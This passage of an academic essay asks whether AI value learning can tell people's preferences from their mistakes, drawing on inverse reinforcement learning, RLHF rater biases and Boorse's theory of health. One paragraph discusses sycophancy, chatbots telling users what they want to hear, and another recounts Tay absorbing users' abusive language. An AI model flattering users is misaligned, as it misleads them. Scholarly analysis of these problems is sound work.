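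Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out separating what people want from their mistakes without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues added some. They assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. This doesn't exclude reversed explanations, so they tried two further assumptions. In one experiment, the machine knew the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations and had to infer them for the other 1,000. In another, it knew no rewards, but started with a planner trained to imitate a perfectly rational agent and adjusted that planner to fit the demonstrators.

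The researchers scored each method by how much reward a perfect planner would earn by following the rewards the machine had inferred, as a share of the most it could earn. These are the averages over all the demonstrators:

| What the machine assumed about the planner | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
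| Learned, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but only when the machine had help beyond the behaviour itself. The method with neither kind of help learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted, yet a designer judging by predictions would have chosen it over the version that started from a rational planner. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, the method without help predicted 72.4% of a perfectly rational demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for the other version.

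Shah and colleagues are cautious about the practical benefit, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the demonstrator was perfectly rational, an exact model of rational planning earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the method that learned from known rewards earned 86.9%. But the exact model earned only 8.7% when the same demonstrator's choices were noisy, so exact planning helps only if the model of the demonstrator is roughly right.

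Shah and colleagues' assumptions would be harder to justify for pensions. They knew the true rewards because they had written them, but with real workers, somebody would have to know what many people wanted before the machine could learn what mistakes they make. A designer can't assume that workers are close to rational about retirement saving either, because that is what we want to find out. Shah and colleagues also say that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so a machine that learned how someone buys shoes might learn little about how she saves.

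### Mistakes that fade and mistakes that last

Irrationality can help a machine infer what a person wants, if the machine understands it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) describe a person who can try for one of two rewards near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her route doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but the machine can learn his preference from this only if it knows he is an optimist. According to Skalse and Abate, the same study found that wrong models of bias can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, and that the errors shrink as the models improve.

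Observing people over time can help separate some of their mistakes from what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person who is still finding out what she likes, such as someone trying different kinds of film. If the average loss from her mistakes shrinks towards zero, a machine can do almost as well as she does by assuming that her latest choice is best, though it may never learn how much better that choice is than the others. If she settles into noisy rationality, the machine can also learn how much she likes each option. Both results depend on the person's mistakes fading, but a worker who never reviews her pension has no occasion to correct hers.

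Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study mistakes that last. Imagine a saver who chooses between funds every year and remembers 40% of bad years as good ones. A fund that does well in half of all years seems to her to do well in 70% of them:

0.5 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.7

A biased saver can choose exactly as an unbiased saver would if the pension fund really did well in 70% of years. Biechy and colleagues prove that no observer who sees only the choices can tell two such people apart, and in their simulations statistical classifiers did no better than guessing. An observer who also saw the results could learn which saver was biased. This is encouraging for pensions because funds publish their returns, but nobody publishes how satisfying a retirement turned out to be.

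Biechy and colleagues also model confirmation bias, in which people discount bad news about an option they already favour. After 1,000 choices, simulated users with this bias had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones. An observer can test for this bias by making the favoured option fail repeatedly, because an unbiased user gives it up while a biased one keeps choosing it. The test needed 16 rounds when the observer could dictate the user's choices and 27 when it couldn't. It can fail for other biases, such as sometimes overlooking a success. It also works only because the researchers assume that each user is one of two known types, and a real person might stick with a failing fund out of habit. The researchers say that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited with real users, and that identifying a bias doesn't mean correcting it or making anybody better off.

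### Good predictions from a wrong model

Skalse and Abate think no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely free of error. Steinhardt and Evans explain why checking a model's predictions can fail to reveal its errors. Suppose someone does a dull task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model that assumes she enjoys dull tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model with the right goal could get all 100 right, but if it is slightly wrong about how she pursues that goal and mispredicts two days, it scores 98, which is lower than the model that is completely wrong about what she wants.

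Missing data make this worse. A machine may have a website's record of every evening a student spends reading course notes, but no record of what she is studying for, such as the exam she passes or the job she gets as a result.

Even deciding what counts as an action requires an assumption. If somebody attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, the blow may or may not be evidence of his values. A video doesn't show which, so labelling the blow as an action in a program means assuming that it reflects what he values.

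### When nobody makes a mistake

Even if people had no biases, their choices would not make their values clear. Suppose Alice and Bob are both perfectly rational, and each can spend money on their own pension, a parent's care, or both. Alice is unsure what matters. She gives a 60% probability to the view that only her own security matters and 40% to the view that only her parent's care matters. Bob is certain that both matter, and he gives his own security 60% of the weight.

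| Use of the money | Score for own security | Score for parent's care | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension only | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Care only | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Some of each | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Alice and Bob both divide their money, and they would make the same choice as each other for any other set of scores. But suppose a machine had good evidence that only one's own security matters. By Alice's own standards, it should then put all her money into the pension, where it would score 10 instead of 7. It should leave Bob's money divided, because he already knows what he values.

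A machine might tell Alice and Bob apart by offering them information. Alice would want to hear an argument about what she owes her parent and might change her plans, whereas Bob would have no use for one. If no such argument is available, or the machine cannot predict how Alice would respond to it, the machine cannot tell them apart from their choices. Real people are harder to interpret than Alice because they may be unsure what matters and also handle that uncertainty badly. A worker who turns down the argument may be as settled as Bob, or she may be putting off a difficult conversation.

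## Whose behaviour sets the standard, and what if everyone makes the same mistake?

Most value learners pool the behaviour of many people. Their designers have to separate each person's wants from her mistakes, and also decide whose behaviour to pool, much as Boorse had to choose his reference classes. Casacuberta, Guersenzvaig and Moyano-Fernández (2022) apply Kingma's criticism of those classes to machine learning in *Justificatory explanations in machine learning*. In their example, the designers of an app that warns people whose snoring is louder than average must decide whose average to use. The designers would not compare a user with obese smokers over 65, which Casacuberta and colleagues regard as a value judgement. But they are writing about health apps, not machines that learn what people want, and each objection to Boorse may be stronger or weaker against value learners.

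### One reward for two kinds of people

Suppose that 70% of people choose option A over option B nine times in ten, and the other 30% choose it one time in ten. The pooled share of choices for A is:

(0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.66

A machine that is given only the pooled choices and assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 infers that A's reward exceeds B's by ln(0.66 ÷ 0.34), which is coincidentally also about 0.66.

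| Whose choices | Share for A | A's reward minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| The 70% | 90% | +2.20 |
| The 30% | 10% | −2.20 |
| Everyone's, pooled | 66% | +0.66 |

The machine has inferred a mild preference for A that nobody has. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes the cause, which is that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everybody treats differences between people as noise around a shared ranking.

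Nor is 0.66 the average of what people want, which is (0.7 × 2.20) − (0.3 × 2.20) = 0.88. Here the two figures at least agree that A is better, but they can disagree. Suppose the minority needs B so badly that it chooses A only one time in a thousand, which implies a reward difference of −6.91. If we can compare the strength of different people's preferences, the average is now:

(0.7 × 2.20) − (0.3 × 6.91) = −0.53

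B is better on average. But the minority already chose B nearly every time, so A's share of the pooled choices has only fallen from 66% to 63%, and the machine still infers an advantage of 0.53 for A.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the machine's data, such as who is answering. They imagine a chatbot that advises American high school students about college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from poor families. Training the chatbot on all users' pooled ratings makes it mention the grant less often, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

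Standard preference learning has been proved to rank options by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an option to each of the others. Suppose that 60% of people rank A first, B second and C third, while 40% rank B first, C second and A third. A gets 60% against each rival, so its Borda count is 0.6. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its count is 0.7 and the machine ranks it first. If the designers had never asked about C, A would have won by 60% to 40%. The values the machine infers therefore depend on which options the designers include, as well as on which people they ask.

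More comparisons of the same kind don't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) has a similar result for data that don't identify the people answering. Other evidence can help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to estimate the average preference from anonymous choices and the time people took to make them.

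A machine can also learn that its data mix different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues had a machine estimate a range of scores for each chatbot answer instead of a single score. It learned from comparisons of answers, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, with no labels showing which were which. In one version of the method, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the machine learned only from the helpfulness comparisons, 77% when it learned only from the harmlessness comparisons, and 53% when it learned from both. The drop shows that something is missing from the data, but it doesn't show whose standard is better. The researchers then ranked answers by the low end of their range, so an answer that some raters would strongly dislike scored badly. That is often sensible for dangerous requests, but it gives the most critical raters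 something close to a veto, so choosing this ranking means deciding whose view should count.

### Altruism in an onion kitchen

Designers could instead learn a separate reward function for each group. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Culturally-attuned AI* with 300 American adults, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each had a minute to cook onion soups in an online game. The chef in the next kitchen, secretly a computer program, had further to walk for onions and kept calling for help. Players could pass an onion across, but this took time from their own cooking. In the first round, White players shared an average of 0.14 onions per soup they delivered, and Latino players shared 0.24.

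The researchers used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to fit a reward function to each group's play. If a player's own onions are worth 1, the other chef's onions were worth 0.08 in the reward learned from White players and 0.27 in the one learned from Latino players. The researchers then gave these values to machines in a new task, where each machine could keep money or donate it to a poorer agent. The machine with the values learned from Latino players donated more often. The study shows that a learned reward can carry a group's tendency into a new situation. However, the researchers matched onions to money by hand and did not test whether people from the two groups would show the same difference when donating.

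It is less clear why the players should be divided into these groups. The standard deviation within each group was more than twice the gap between the groups' averages. Oliveira and colleagues note that gender and political leaning also influenced how people played, and 78% of the White players were women, compared with 52% of the Latino players. The researchers could have used the same games to train a "male" machine and a "female" one. They chose cultural groups because they were interested in culture, which is a good reason, but the players' behaviour did not determine that choice. Kingma's objection about reference classes is therefore stronger here than against Boorse, who can defend separate classes for men and women by pointing to differences in how their bodies work.

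The timing of the observations mattered too. In the second round, players swapped kitchens, and the program helped half of them. Those players shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others shared about as much as before. A machine trained on the third round would have learned a different value for altruism than one trained on the first, even though the same people had played both rounds only minutes apart.

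Oliveira and colleagues warn that a machine that learns a group's typical behaviour will also learn the group's prejudices if they are common enough. They suggest adding filters to stop the machine from learning or acting on those prejudices. Whoever designs such a filter needs a standard other than what is typical in the group.

### Letting the data choose the groups

An algorithm can sort people by what they choose instead of by who they are. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) applied one to 388 Swiss train travellers who had each chosen between two routes nine times. The model matched 80.7% of the travellers' choices with one set of weights for time, cost and comfort, and 84.5% with three groups. About 262 travellers cared mostly about comfort, 88 mostly about time and 38 mostly about cost. Business trips made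 up 23% of the group that cared about time but only 9% of the whole sample, which suggests that the groups reflect real differences, since the algorithm had no information about why anyone was travelling.

But there could be any number of groups from one to 388. More groups generally fit people better but are harder to tell apart, and the algorithm always used as many as the researchers allowed. Two groups scored best on the researchers' own measure of this trade-off, but they chose three because two fitted the travellers hardly any better than one.

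Sorting people by their behaviour can also hide mistakes. An algorithm that sorted pension savers this way might well group together everyone who never opens the form and infer that they value the default plan. Similarly, if heavy drinkers were compared only with each other, their damaged livers would count as healthy.

Value learning can treat each person as a class of one, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did in their simulations of firefighters and drivers. Boorse's theory can't do this, because everybody is typical of herself and so everyone would count as healthy. But what a woman wants does not depend on what other women want, so the reference-class objection is much weaker against a machine that serves only her and has plenty of evidence about her. The objection returns when a single decision has to serve many people, such as the choice of a default contribution rate, or when the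 machine uses other people's choices to work out which of her own are mistakes.

### A mistake that everyone makes

In the polluted city, damaged lungs counted as healthy because most people had them. Similarly, a machine that looks for mistakes by comparing people with one another will miss a mistake they all make. Suppose three people compare a long answer with an equally good short one, and their biases towards long answers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 units of reward. Each bias is the sum of the average, 0.4, and a deviation of −0.2, 0 or +0.2.

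*BA-DPO* (2026) proves that a model trained on such judgements can absorb the average bias into its reward, because that bias depends only on the question and the answer, but not each person's deviation from the average, which depends on who is judging. So the model learns to rate long answers 0.4 higher, and only the deviations show up as disagreement. If all three people had a bias of exactly 0.4, there would be no disagreement.

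Adding more people with the same average bias only makes the estimate of 0.4 more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about raters who work in the same conditions. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training language models on people's judgements.) Neural networks cope fairly well with random errors in their training data, but not with errors that all point the same way.

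*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) concerns chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. It is not obvious that such a chatbot has gone wrong. If a program checks a machine's answers, for example by running tests on its code, a reward that favours wrong answers is a fault in the checker. But if the reward is supposed to reflect what people prefer, and people prefer answers that agree with them, a reward for agreeing is accurate. We can call it a bias only if we think people should have preferred something else.

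The objection about universal disease therefore applies only to value-learning methods that find mistakes by comparing people. A shared mistake can show up in other ways. Someone who plans to wait a day for $110, but takes $100 when the time comes, is inconsistent even if everyone else does the same, although this doesn't show whether the plan or the later choice was the mistake. Researchers can also compare behaviour under different conditions, much as Boorse compares polluted lungs with what they could do in cleaner air. The American company that made employees choose a contribution rate by a deadline allowed such a comparison, but deciding which enrolment system revealed what employees wanted still requires an assumption.

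Doctors have dealt with a nearly universal condition by using a different comparison group. Almost everyone's bones get thinner with age, so most old people's bones are normal compared with those of other old people. The World Health Organization instead defines osteoporosis as a bone density at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young women. Binney (2022) explains in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture* that the comparison group is white American women in their twenties, even when the patient is a 75-year-old man on another continent. If young women's bone densities follow a bell curve, about 0.6% of them fall below this threshold, compared with about 30% of women past the menopause.

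By Boorse's theory, this comparison group is the wrong age and, for men, the wrong sex. He has suggested that old age may not be a proper stage of life with its own norms, but he admits that menopause would then be a disease, which doctors don't accept. Binney finds that doctors chose the group for the practical purpose of predicting fractures. Men and women with the same measured bone density have about the same risk of breaking a bone, so doctors thought they should get the same diagnosis.

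A value learner could copy the doctors and judge behaviour by its results, however common the behaviour is. This works for bones because hardly anyone disputes that a broken hip is bad. Some results of saving too little are nearly as clearly bad, such as being unable to heat one's home at 80. But many workers are choosing between a comfortable old age and an easier middle age, and people disagree about which matters more.

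### When does a choice count as an error?

Boorse needs a cut-off between healthy and diseased functioning, and admits that its exact position is a convention. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can often do without one, because it gives every choice some probability of being a slip and so doesn't have to sort choices into errors and genuine preferences. Hausman similarly compares the health of two hips without drawing a line between healthy and unhealthy ones.

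Designers who want to remove bad data need a threshold for deciding what to remove. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method that scores each human judgement by its influence on the trained model and flags the judgement as biased if the score passes a threshold. It was better than the alternatives at finding judgements that favoured long or flattering answers. But the researchers had added the biased judgements themselves, and the method needs a second set of judgements that somebody has already vetted for bias. Designers can change how many judgements the method flags by moving the threshold, but what counts as bias still depends on the vetted set.

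The cut-off also raises a problem for value learning that it doesn't raise for Boorse. In the lung example, a score of 132 was as unusual as a score of 68, but physiologists could tell that only the low score was unhealthy because they know what lungs are for. Suppose that 2% of workers save nothing and another 2% save 30% of their pay. To classify saving nothing as an error and saving 30% as prudence, a machine would need a prior assumption that saving more is better, which is the sort of judgement it is meant to infer from behaviour.

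### How wants differ from kidneys

People, unlike kidneys, can say that they disapprove of what they do. Most employees in the American survey, for example, thought they were saving too little. This gives value learning a way to handle mistakes that everyone makes. If everybody procrastinates, everybody may also wish they didn't, and a machine can then judge each person's behaviour by her own standard instead of by what is typical. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, so the machine has to assume that people are sincere.

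People may not answer sincerely if they know how the machine will use their answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that people can sometimes get a better result under the Borda count by misstating their preferences. In the example with three options, B won although 60% of people liked A best. If those people claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, C's would rise to 0.5, and A would win with 0.6.

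Wants also depend on people's attitudes in a way that health does not. Casacuberta and colleagues repeat the philosopher Thomas Schramme's example of an ambitious athlete who never has any professional success. She may be miserable about it, but she isn't ill. Whether her career has gone well for her depends partly on what she hoped for, but her kidneys work or fail whatever she thinks of them. Kingma's argument threatens Boorse because he claims that facts alone determine who is healthy. A value learner is supposed to take people's values into account, so it is no objection that values are involved. However, its designers also bring in their own values when they decide whom to pool and what to ask, and the people whose behaviour the machine learns from may not share them.

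The last difference makes mistakes more dangerous in value learning than in Boorse's theory. As Kingma notes, Boorse doesn't think that calling a condition a disease means anyone ought to treat it, so even if he has chosen the wrong reference class, it doesn't follow from his theory that anyone should act on the result. A machine that maximises a learned reward does act on mistakes in that reward, and may exaggerate them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives the example of a bias that raises the share of people who prefer one answer from 50% to 53%. The reward difference is only 0.12, but a machine that always gives the answer with the higher reward would give the favoured one every time.

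The same thing happens to the people who choose between A and B. Left to themselves, they choose A 66% of the time. A machine that maximises the pooled reward gives everyone A every time, including the 30% who nearly always choose B. Its designers could instead have it match the typical split, as Abbeel and Ng's method does, giving A to 66% of people and B to 34%. But without data on who prefers which, it would give B to about a third of the people who prefer A, and A to about two-thirds of those who prefer B.

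## Do people and language models mix up the common with the good?

"Normal" has long meant both average and ideal, and psychologists have found that people's answers about what is normal reflect both meanings at once. A designer who asks people what is normal, to avoid measuring what is typical, is therefore likely to get a mixture of the two. Some evidence suggests a similar mixture in the output of language models and in the judgements of the people who rate that output.

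### What people call normal

In *Normality* (2017), Bear and Knobe asked 92 people online about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. About a third guessed the average amount, another third gave the ideal amount, and the rest gave the normal amount. For television, the mean answers were 4.0 hours for the average, 2.3 for the ideal and 3.0 for the normal. For lies told in a week, they were 24 for the average, just under 3 for the ideal and 8 for the normal.

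The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, twice as many as chance would produce. In a statistical model of all 20, the average had about twice the weight of the ideal. In one of the six exceptions, people guessed that the average taxpayer cheats by $605 and put the ideal at $136, but called $637 normal. When Bear, Knobe and a colleague repeated the study with a larger sample, three of the six exceptions recurred, so something besides the average and the ideal probably affects what people call normal. The researchers had picked quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, so the result doesn't show how often the normal amount falls between the two in everyday life.

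Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool called a stagnar to test whether changing the ideal changes what people consider normal. Each of 302 people saw pictures of 100 stagnars, one second each, with a grade from A to F for how good each was for hunting. The researchers varied both the typical length and the best length. Some people then adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar, and both lengths affected the length they chose. Others adjusted it to show an average stagnar, and their answers moved slightly away from the best length.

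So people can keep track of an average when asked for one, and a designer who wants statistics should ask what is average, not what is "normal". Other words bring in values too. Bear and Knobe had 542 people rate short descriptions of things such as grandmothers and cars. People rated a grandmother who is sometimes grumpy as more average than one who is always sweet and tells stories while she knits, but rated the sweet one as a better example of a grandmother. The effect was much weaker when 101 people judged whether an amount was large or small, with the average having a weight of 0.97 and the ideal 0.04.

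### From common to right

People also infer what is good from what is common. Bear and Knobe describe an experiment by Roberts, Gelman and Ho, who told children that the members of a group always eat orange berries. The children concluded that it would be wrong for a member to eat a different kind. In another study, children watched an adult confidently perform an action and then protested when somebody else did it differently.

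Bear and Knobe suggest that these children learn that eating orange berries is normal, and that their idea of the normal already includes approval. This would explain why they so easily treat a frequent habit as a duty, without having to infer one from the other. It remains a hypothesis, since a child could also suppose that there must be some reason for a habit everyone keeps.

Adults seem to make a similar inference, which Lindström and colleagues (2018) call the "common is moral" heuristic. In nine experiments, people judged both selfish and altruistic behaviour to be more moral when it was common than when it was rare. A designer who asks people what is right instead of what is normal may therefore still get answers that depend partly on how often those people have seen the behaviour.

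### What comes to mind

In 2020 Bear, Knobe and others ran a larger experiment, with 1,200 people, on an invented activity called flubbing. Participants saw 100 amounts of time that people spend flubbing, each with a health grade, and then gave the first number of minutes that came to mind. When the best grades went to long or short times, these numbers were closer to the healthier end than the participants' own estimates of the average. When the best grades went to times in the middle, the numbers and the estimates did not differ significantly. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) uses this experiment as the model for its work on language models.

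The formula that best fitted their answers multiplies how common an amount is by a term for how good it is:

P(amount comes to mind) ∝ frequency × exp(value)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that 30% of people watch two hours of television a day and 70% watch four, and that people value watching two hours 1 unit more than watching four. The weights are 0.3 × 2.72 ≈ 0.82 for two hours and 0.7 for four, so two hours comes to mind 53.8% of the time, although most people watch four.

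A machine that treated these answers as statistics would conclude that most people watch two hours. If it treated them as noisily rational choices, it would infer a difference in value of ln(0.538 ÷ 0.462), or about 0.15, when the true difference is 1. It could recover the true difference by dividing out the frequencies, but it would need viewing figures from another source to do so. Reports of what is normal are therefore poor evidence about what is common or what is good, unless the machine already has independent evidence about one of them.

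Asking for the average avoids some of this, but people may not know the average. Participants in the first study guessed that people tell 24 lies a week, while the mean guess in the 2020 research was below 10.

### A hobby called glubbing

Language models produce text by sampling, which means picking each next word at random according to probabilities the model has computed. Sivaprasad and colleagues wanted to know whether these samples reflect only what is common. For each quantity, they asked a model in separate conversations for the average (A), for the ideal (I), and for the first number that comes to mind, which they call the sample (S). They then calculated:

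α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below, so α is positive whenever the sample lies on the ideal side of the average. Dividing α by the distance between the average and the ideal gives a version that is 0 at the average and 1 at the ideal. The measure works for people too. In the 2020 study, people put the average for television at 3.38 hours and the ideal at 1.63, and the first number that came to mind was 2.87:

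(3.38 − 2.87) ÷ (3.38 − 1.63) ≈ 0.29

The sample was 29% of the way from the average to the ideal.

A model's training text contains a lot about television, so the researchers also used an invented hobby, "glubbing". Their prompt listed the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, with a mean of 45, and a grade for each. One version described glubbing as healthy and gave longer hours better grades, while another gave shorter hours better grades. Over 100 runs of each, the model's samples averaged 46 hours when more was better and 31 when less was better. When the researchers raised the mean to 445, the samples averaged 489 and 442. Random grades produced no significant shift, so describing the health effects was apparently not enough by itself. This is good evidence that information about value can change the numbers a model produces, although the size of the change was erratic.

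The evidence from everyday quantities is harder to assess. Sivaprasad and colleagues report a shift towards the ideal for 304 of 444 concepts, or 68%. According to their online summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the shift appeared across 15 models and was stronger in larger models and in those trained on instructions or human feedback. In a medical test, they had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, act as a doctor and estimate recovery times. The sampled times were shorter than the model's stated average significantly more often than chance would predict. A hospital that used such estimates to plan discharges might send patients home too early.

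However, one set of results in the paper's appendix calls for caution, because it is no evidence of a pull towards the ideal. It covers 36 quantities from the research on people, and for 24 of them GPT-4's sample lay on the ideal side of its average. But 32 of the 36 samples were between 2 and 6, whatever the question was about. For calories eaten in a day, the sample was 3.7, although the model's average was 2,400 and its ideal 2,000. For most of these quantities the ideal is lower than the average, and the average is well above 3, so a program that answered 3 to every question would have landed on the ideal side for 26 of the 36, two more than GPT-4.

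*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests why this might happen. When the researchers asked models to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of the replies were the same option. A lopsided sample may therefore come from a fault in how such models pick at random and have nothing to do with values. Somebody should check the larger set of concepts for the same problem. This fault can't explain the glubbing results, where the samples followed both the hours and the grades.

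*Prescriptive Bias in LLM Sampling*, an informal re-run from May 2026, asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, simply for quantities such as "the number of hours a person sleeps in a night". The answers shifted towards the ideal for only 11 of 25 quantities. In a test with invented activities, the shift almost disappeared when the prompt said to ignore the grades. The project was small, with ten runs per question, but its results fit the suspicion that the effect depends heavily on the model and the wording.

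Even when a model's samples move towards an ideal, people may not share that ideal. GPT-4 gave an ideal of exactly zero for 19 of the 36 quantities, while people did so for only one. For example, people put the ideal share of high school students who drink under age at about 14%, while GPT-4 put it at zero. In that case, a designer who used a model's samples in place of a survey would learn neither what people do nor what they think is best.

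### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the human ratings of answers used to train chatbots contain a "typicality bias", because raters systematically favour familiar text. One of their tests used 6,874 pairs of answers, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Raters tended to prefer the answer to which a base model, meaning one not yet trained on such ratings, gave a higher probability, even when both answers were equally correct.

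Training can turn a mild preference of this kind into a strong one. Besides rewarding answers that raters like, developers usually penalise a model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. Let β be the strength of the penalty. Suppose also that raters' scores are the quality of the answer plus a bonus for familiarity, equal to a times the logarithm of the answer's probability in the base model. The best the model can do under these rules is:

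new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + a/β) × exp(quality ÷ β)

Take two equally good jokes, one with a probability of 60% in the base model and the other with 40%. If raters don't care about familiarity, a is 0 and the probabilities stay at 60% and 40%. If a is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6:

0.6⁶ ÷ (0.6⁶ + 0.4⁶) ≈ 0.92

The more familiar joke now appears 92% of the time, although it is no better than the other. The values of a and β are illustrative, but the result resembles what users see when they repeatedly ask a chatbot for a joke and keep getting the same one, which researchers call mode collapse. Zhang and colleagues counter it by asking the model for several answers and a probability for each, which restores some of the variety without retraining.

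Other research supports part of this account. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding that training on example answers preserved variety, while training on preferences reduced it. But the same paper describes another cause. Some models keep writing stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse, and Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one model to 3,053 stories in its training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained on examples can produce more varied text than the people they are supposed to match. Raters' taste for the familiar is probably one of several causes of mode collapse.

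Raters' taste for familiar text may not be a mistake. Familiar text is often easier to read, and a rater who likes it is reporting a real preference. But raters see only two answers at a time, so they can't object that thousands of other users will get the same one. This is a problem for value learning because a reward model trained on these judgements scores answers higher for being common, and those scores are taken to measure how good the answers are. In the pension example, the machine counted people's choices, and its designer could see that any claim about what was good needed a further premise. With ratings, the raters have already treated the common as good to some extent, and the scores don't show how much.

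### When a common phrase becomes a rule

People also read what models write, and it may affect their idea of how good writing looks. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, ask when a phrase that is merely common in models' output becomes a norm, meaning a standard by which people judge other text. They propose three markers:

- Correction: editors, teachers or automated checkers treat departures from the phrase as errors.
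- Expectation: people expect others to use it and believe that others expect the same of them, so leaving it out calls for an explanation.
- Codification: the phrase enters templates, style guides or marking schemes.

They imagine teachers who use a model to draft feedback on students' work, reuse its phrases from class to class, and eventually write them into the marking scheme. A student who puts the same point differently may then lose marks, even though nobody decided that the model's wording was better and people may not know where it came from.

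A small influence can add up if it lasts. Suppose that 20% of school reports contain a certain phrase, and that models use it in 80% of the reports they write. Each year, models write 10% of the reports, and teachers write the rest, using the phrase as often as it appeared the year before. After one year its share is 26%. After ten years it is:

80% − (60% × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 59%

Liapis and Panagopoulos offer the markers as conditions to look for and do not claim that any phrase has met them. Existing studies mostly concern the spread of particular words. One estimates that people used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. But a word can become common without anyone treating its absence as an error.

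Liapis and Panagopoulos also deny that frequency gives a phrase any authority. They attribute its authority to the people who correct others' usage, expect the phrase and codify it. These three markers show what people treat as correct, but not whether the phrase is any good, just as the code of duelling did not settle whether Winchilsea ought to fight.

The practical worry for value learning is that people who rate a new model's answers may have learned from earlier models what a good answer looks like. Their approval would then no longer be independent evidence that the answers are good. A developer could compare their ratings with those of people who have had little contact with chatbots, but such people are getting harder to find.

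People don't always approve of what is familiar, though, and some writers came to avoid "delve" because it had become common. The word became markedly less common in the abstracts of scientific papers after people publicised it as typical of ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta, whose study Liapis and Panagopoulos cite, think authors had begun to choose and edit the models' output differently.

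## What further premise could take a learner from common behaviour to what is good?

A designer who wants a machine to learn what is good from common behaviour has to add a premise that connects the two. Five candidates have serious support. The good might be what people would want if they were informed and had reflected. Following a community's shared practices might be appropriate in itself. The judgements of many people might be strong evidence of the truth. Typical behaviour might at least be fairly safe, because it is rarely disastrous. Or a machine might start from principles that people have stated, and use behaviour only to help apply them.

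### Does a premise only move the gap?

Designers often assume that a person has a utility function and then estimate it from data. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects that this only moves the is–ought gap into the assumption, which is itself a normative commitment that looks like a modelling choice.

This objection conflates the psychological assumption that a worker's wants fit a utility function, which may be false, with the normative assumption that a machine ought to maximise that function. Someone could think that her wants fit one perfectly and still say that the machine ought to do something else.

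Spizzirri is right that the normative assumption doesn't come from the data. But every argument for doing something needs a normative premise, including a doctor's argument for setting a broken leg. Moving the gap can also be worthwhile if it puts the premise where people can examine it. The two designers who disagreed about default pensions had built their premises into likelihoods, and writing down the numbers showed exactly where they differed. Some premises are also much easier to accept than others. Few people would reject "a machine that manages pensions ought not to leave workers destitute", while "workers ought to do whatever is common" is plainly false.

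Spizzirri thinks the real danger comes when designers close a specification, which means they stop revising it in response to the process it governs. Spizzirri doesn't think retraining a machine on newer preferences solves this, because each round only sets another fixed target. The alternative would be a machine whose values keep developing through its dealings with people.

That proposal needs a premise too, because interacting with people can make a machine worse. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, describe Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that adapted to the people who tweeted at it. They sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay's replies became similar, and Microsoft ended the experiment. Spizzirri could answer that Tay only picked up phrases and never revised any understanding of values. Even so, somebody needs a standard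 for judging whether a machine is developing well or badly.

### What people would want if they knew more

In the 1980s the philosophers Peter Railton and David Lewis defended versions of the idea that the good is what people would want under better conditions. For Railton, roughly, a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid knowledge of her situation and made no errors of reasoning. For Lewis, a thing is valuable if we would desire to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a similar idea.

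This premise allows for mistakes that everybody makes. If every worker in a company would choose to save more after vividly imagining life at 80, then saving more is better for all of them, even though none of them does.

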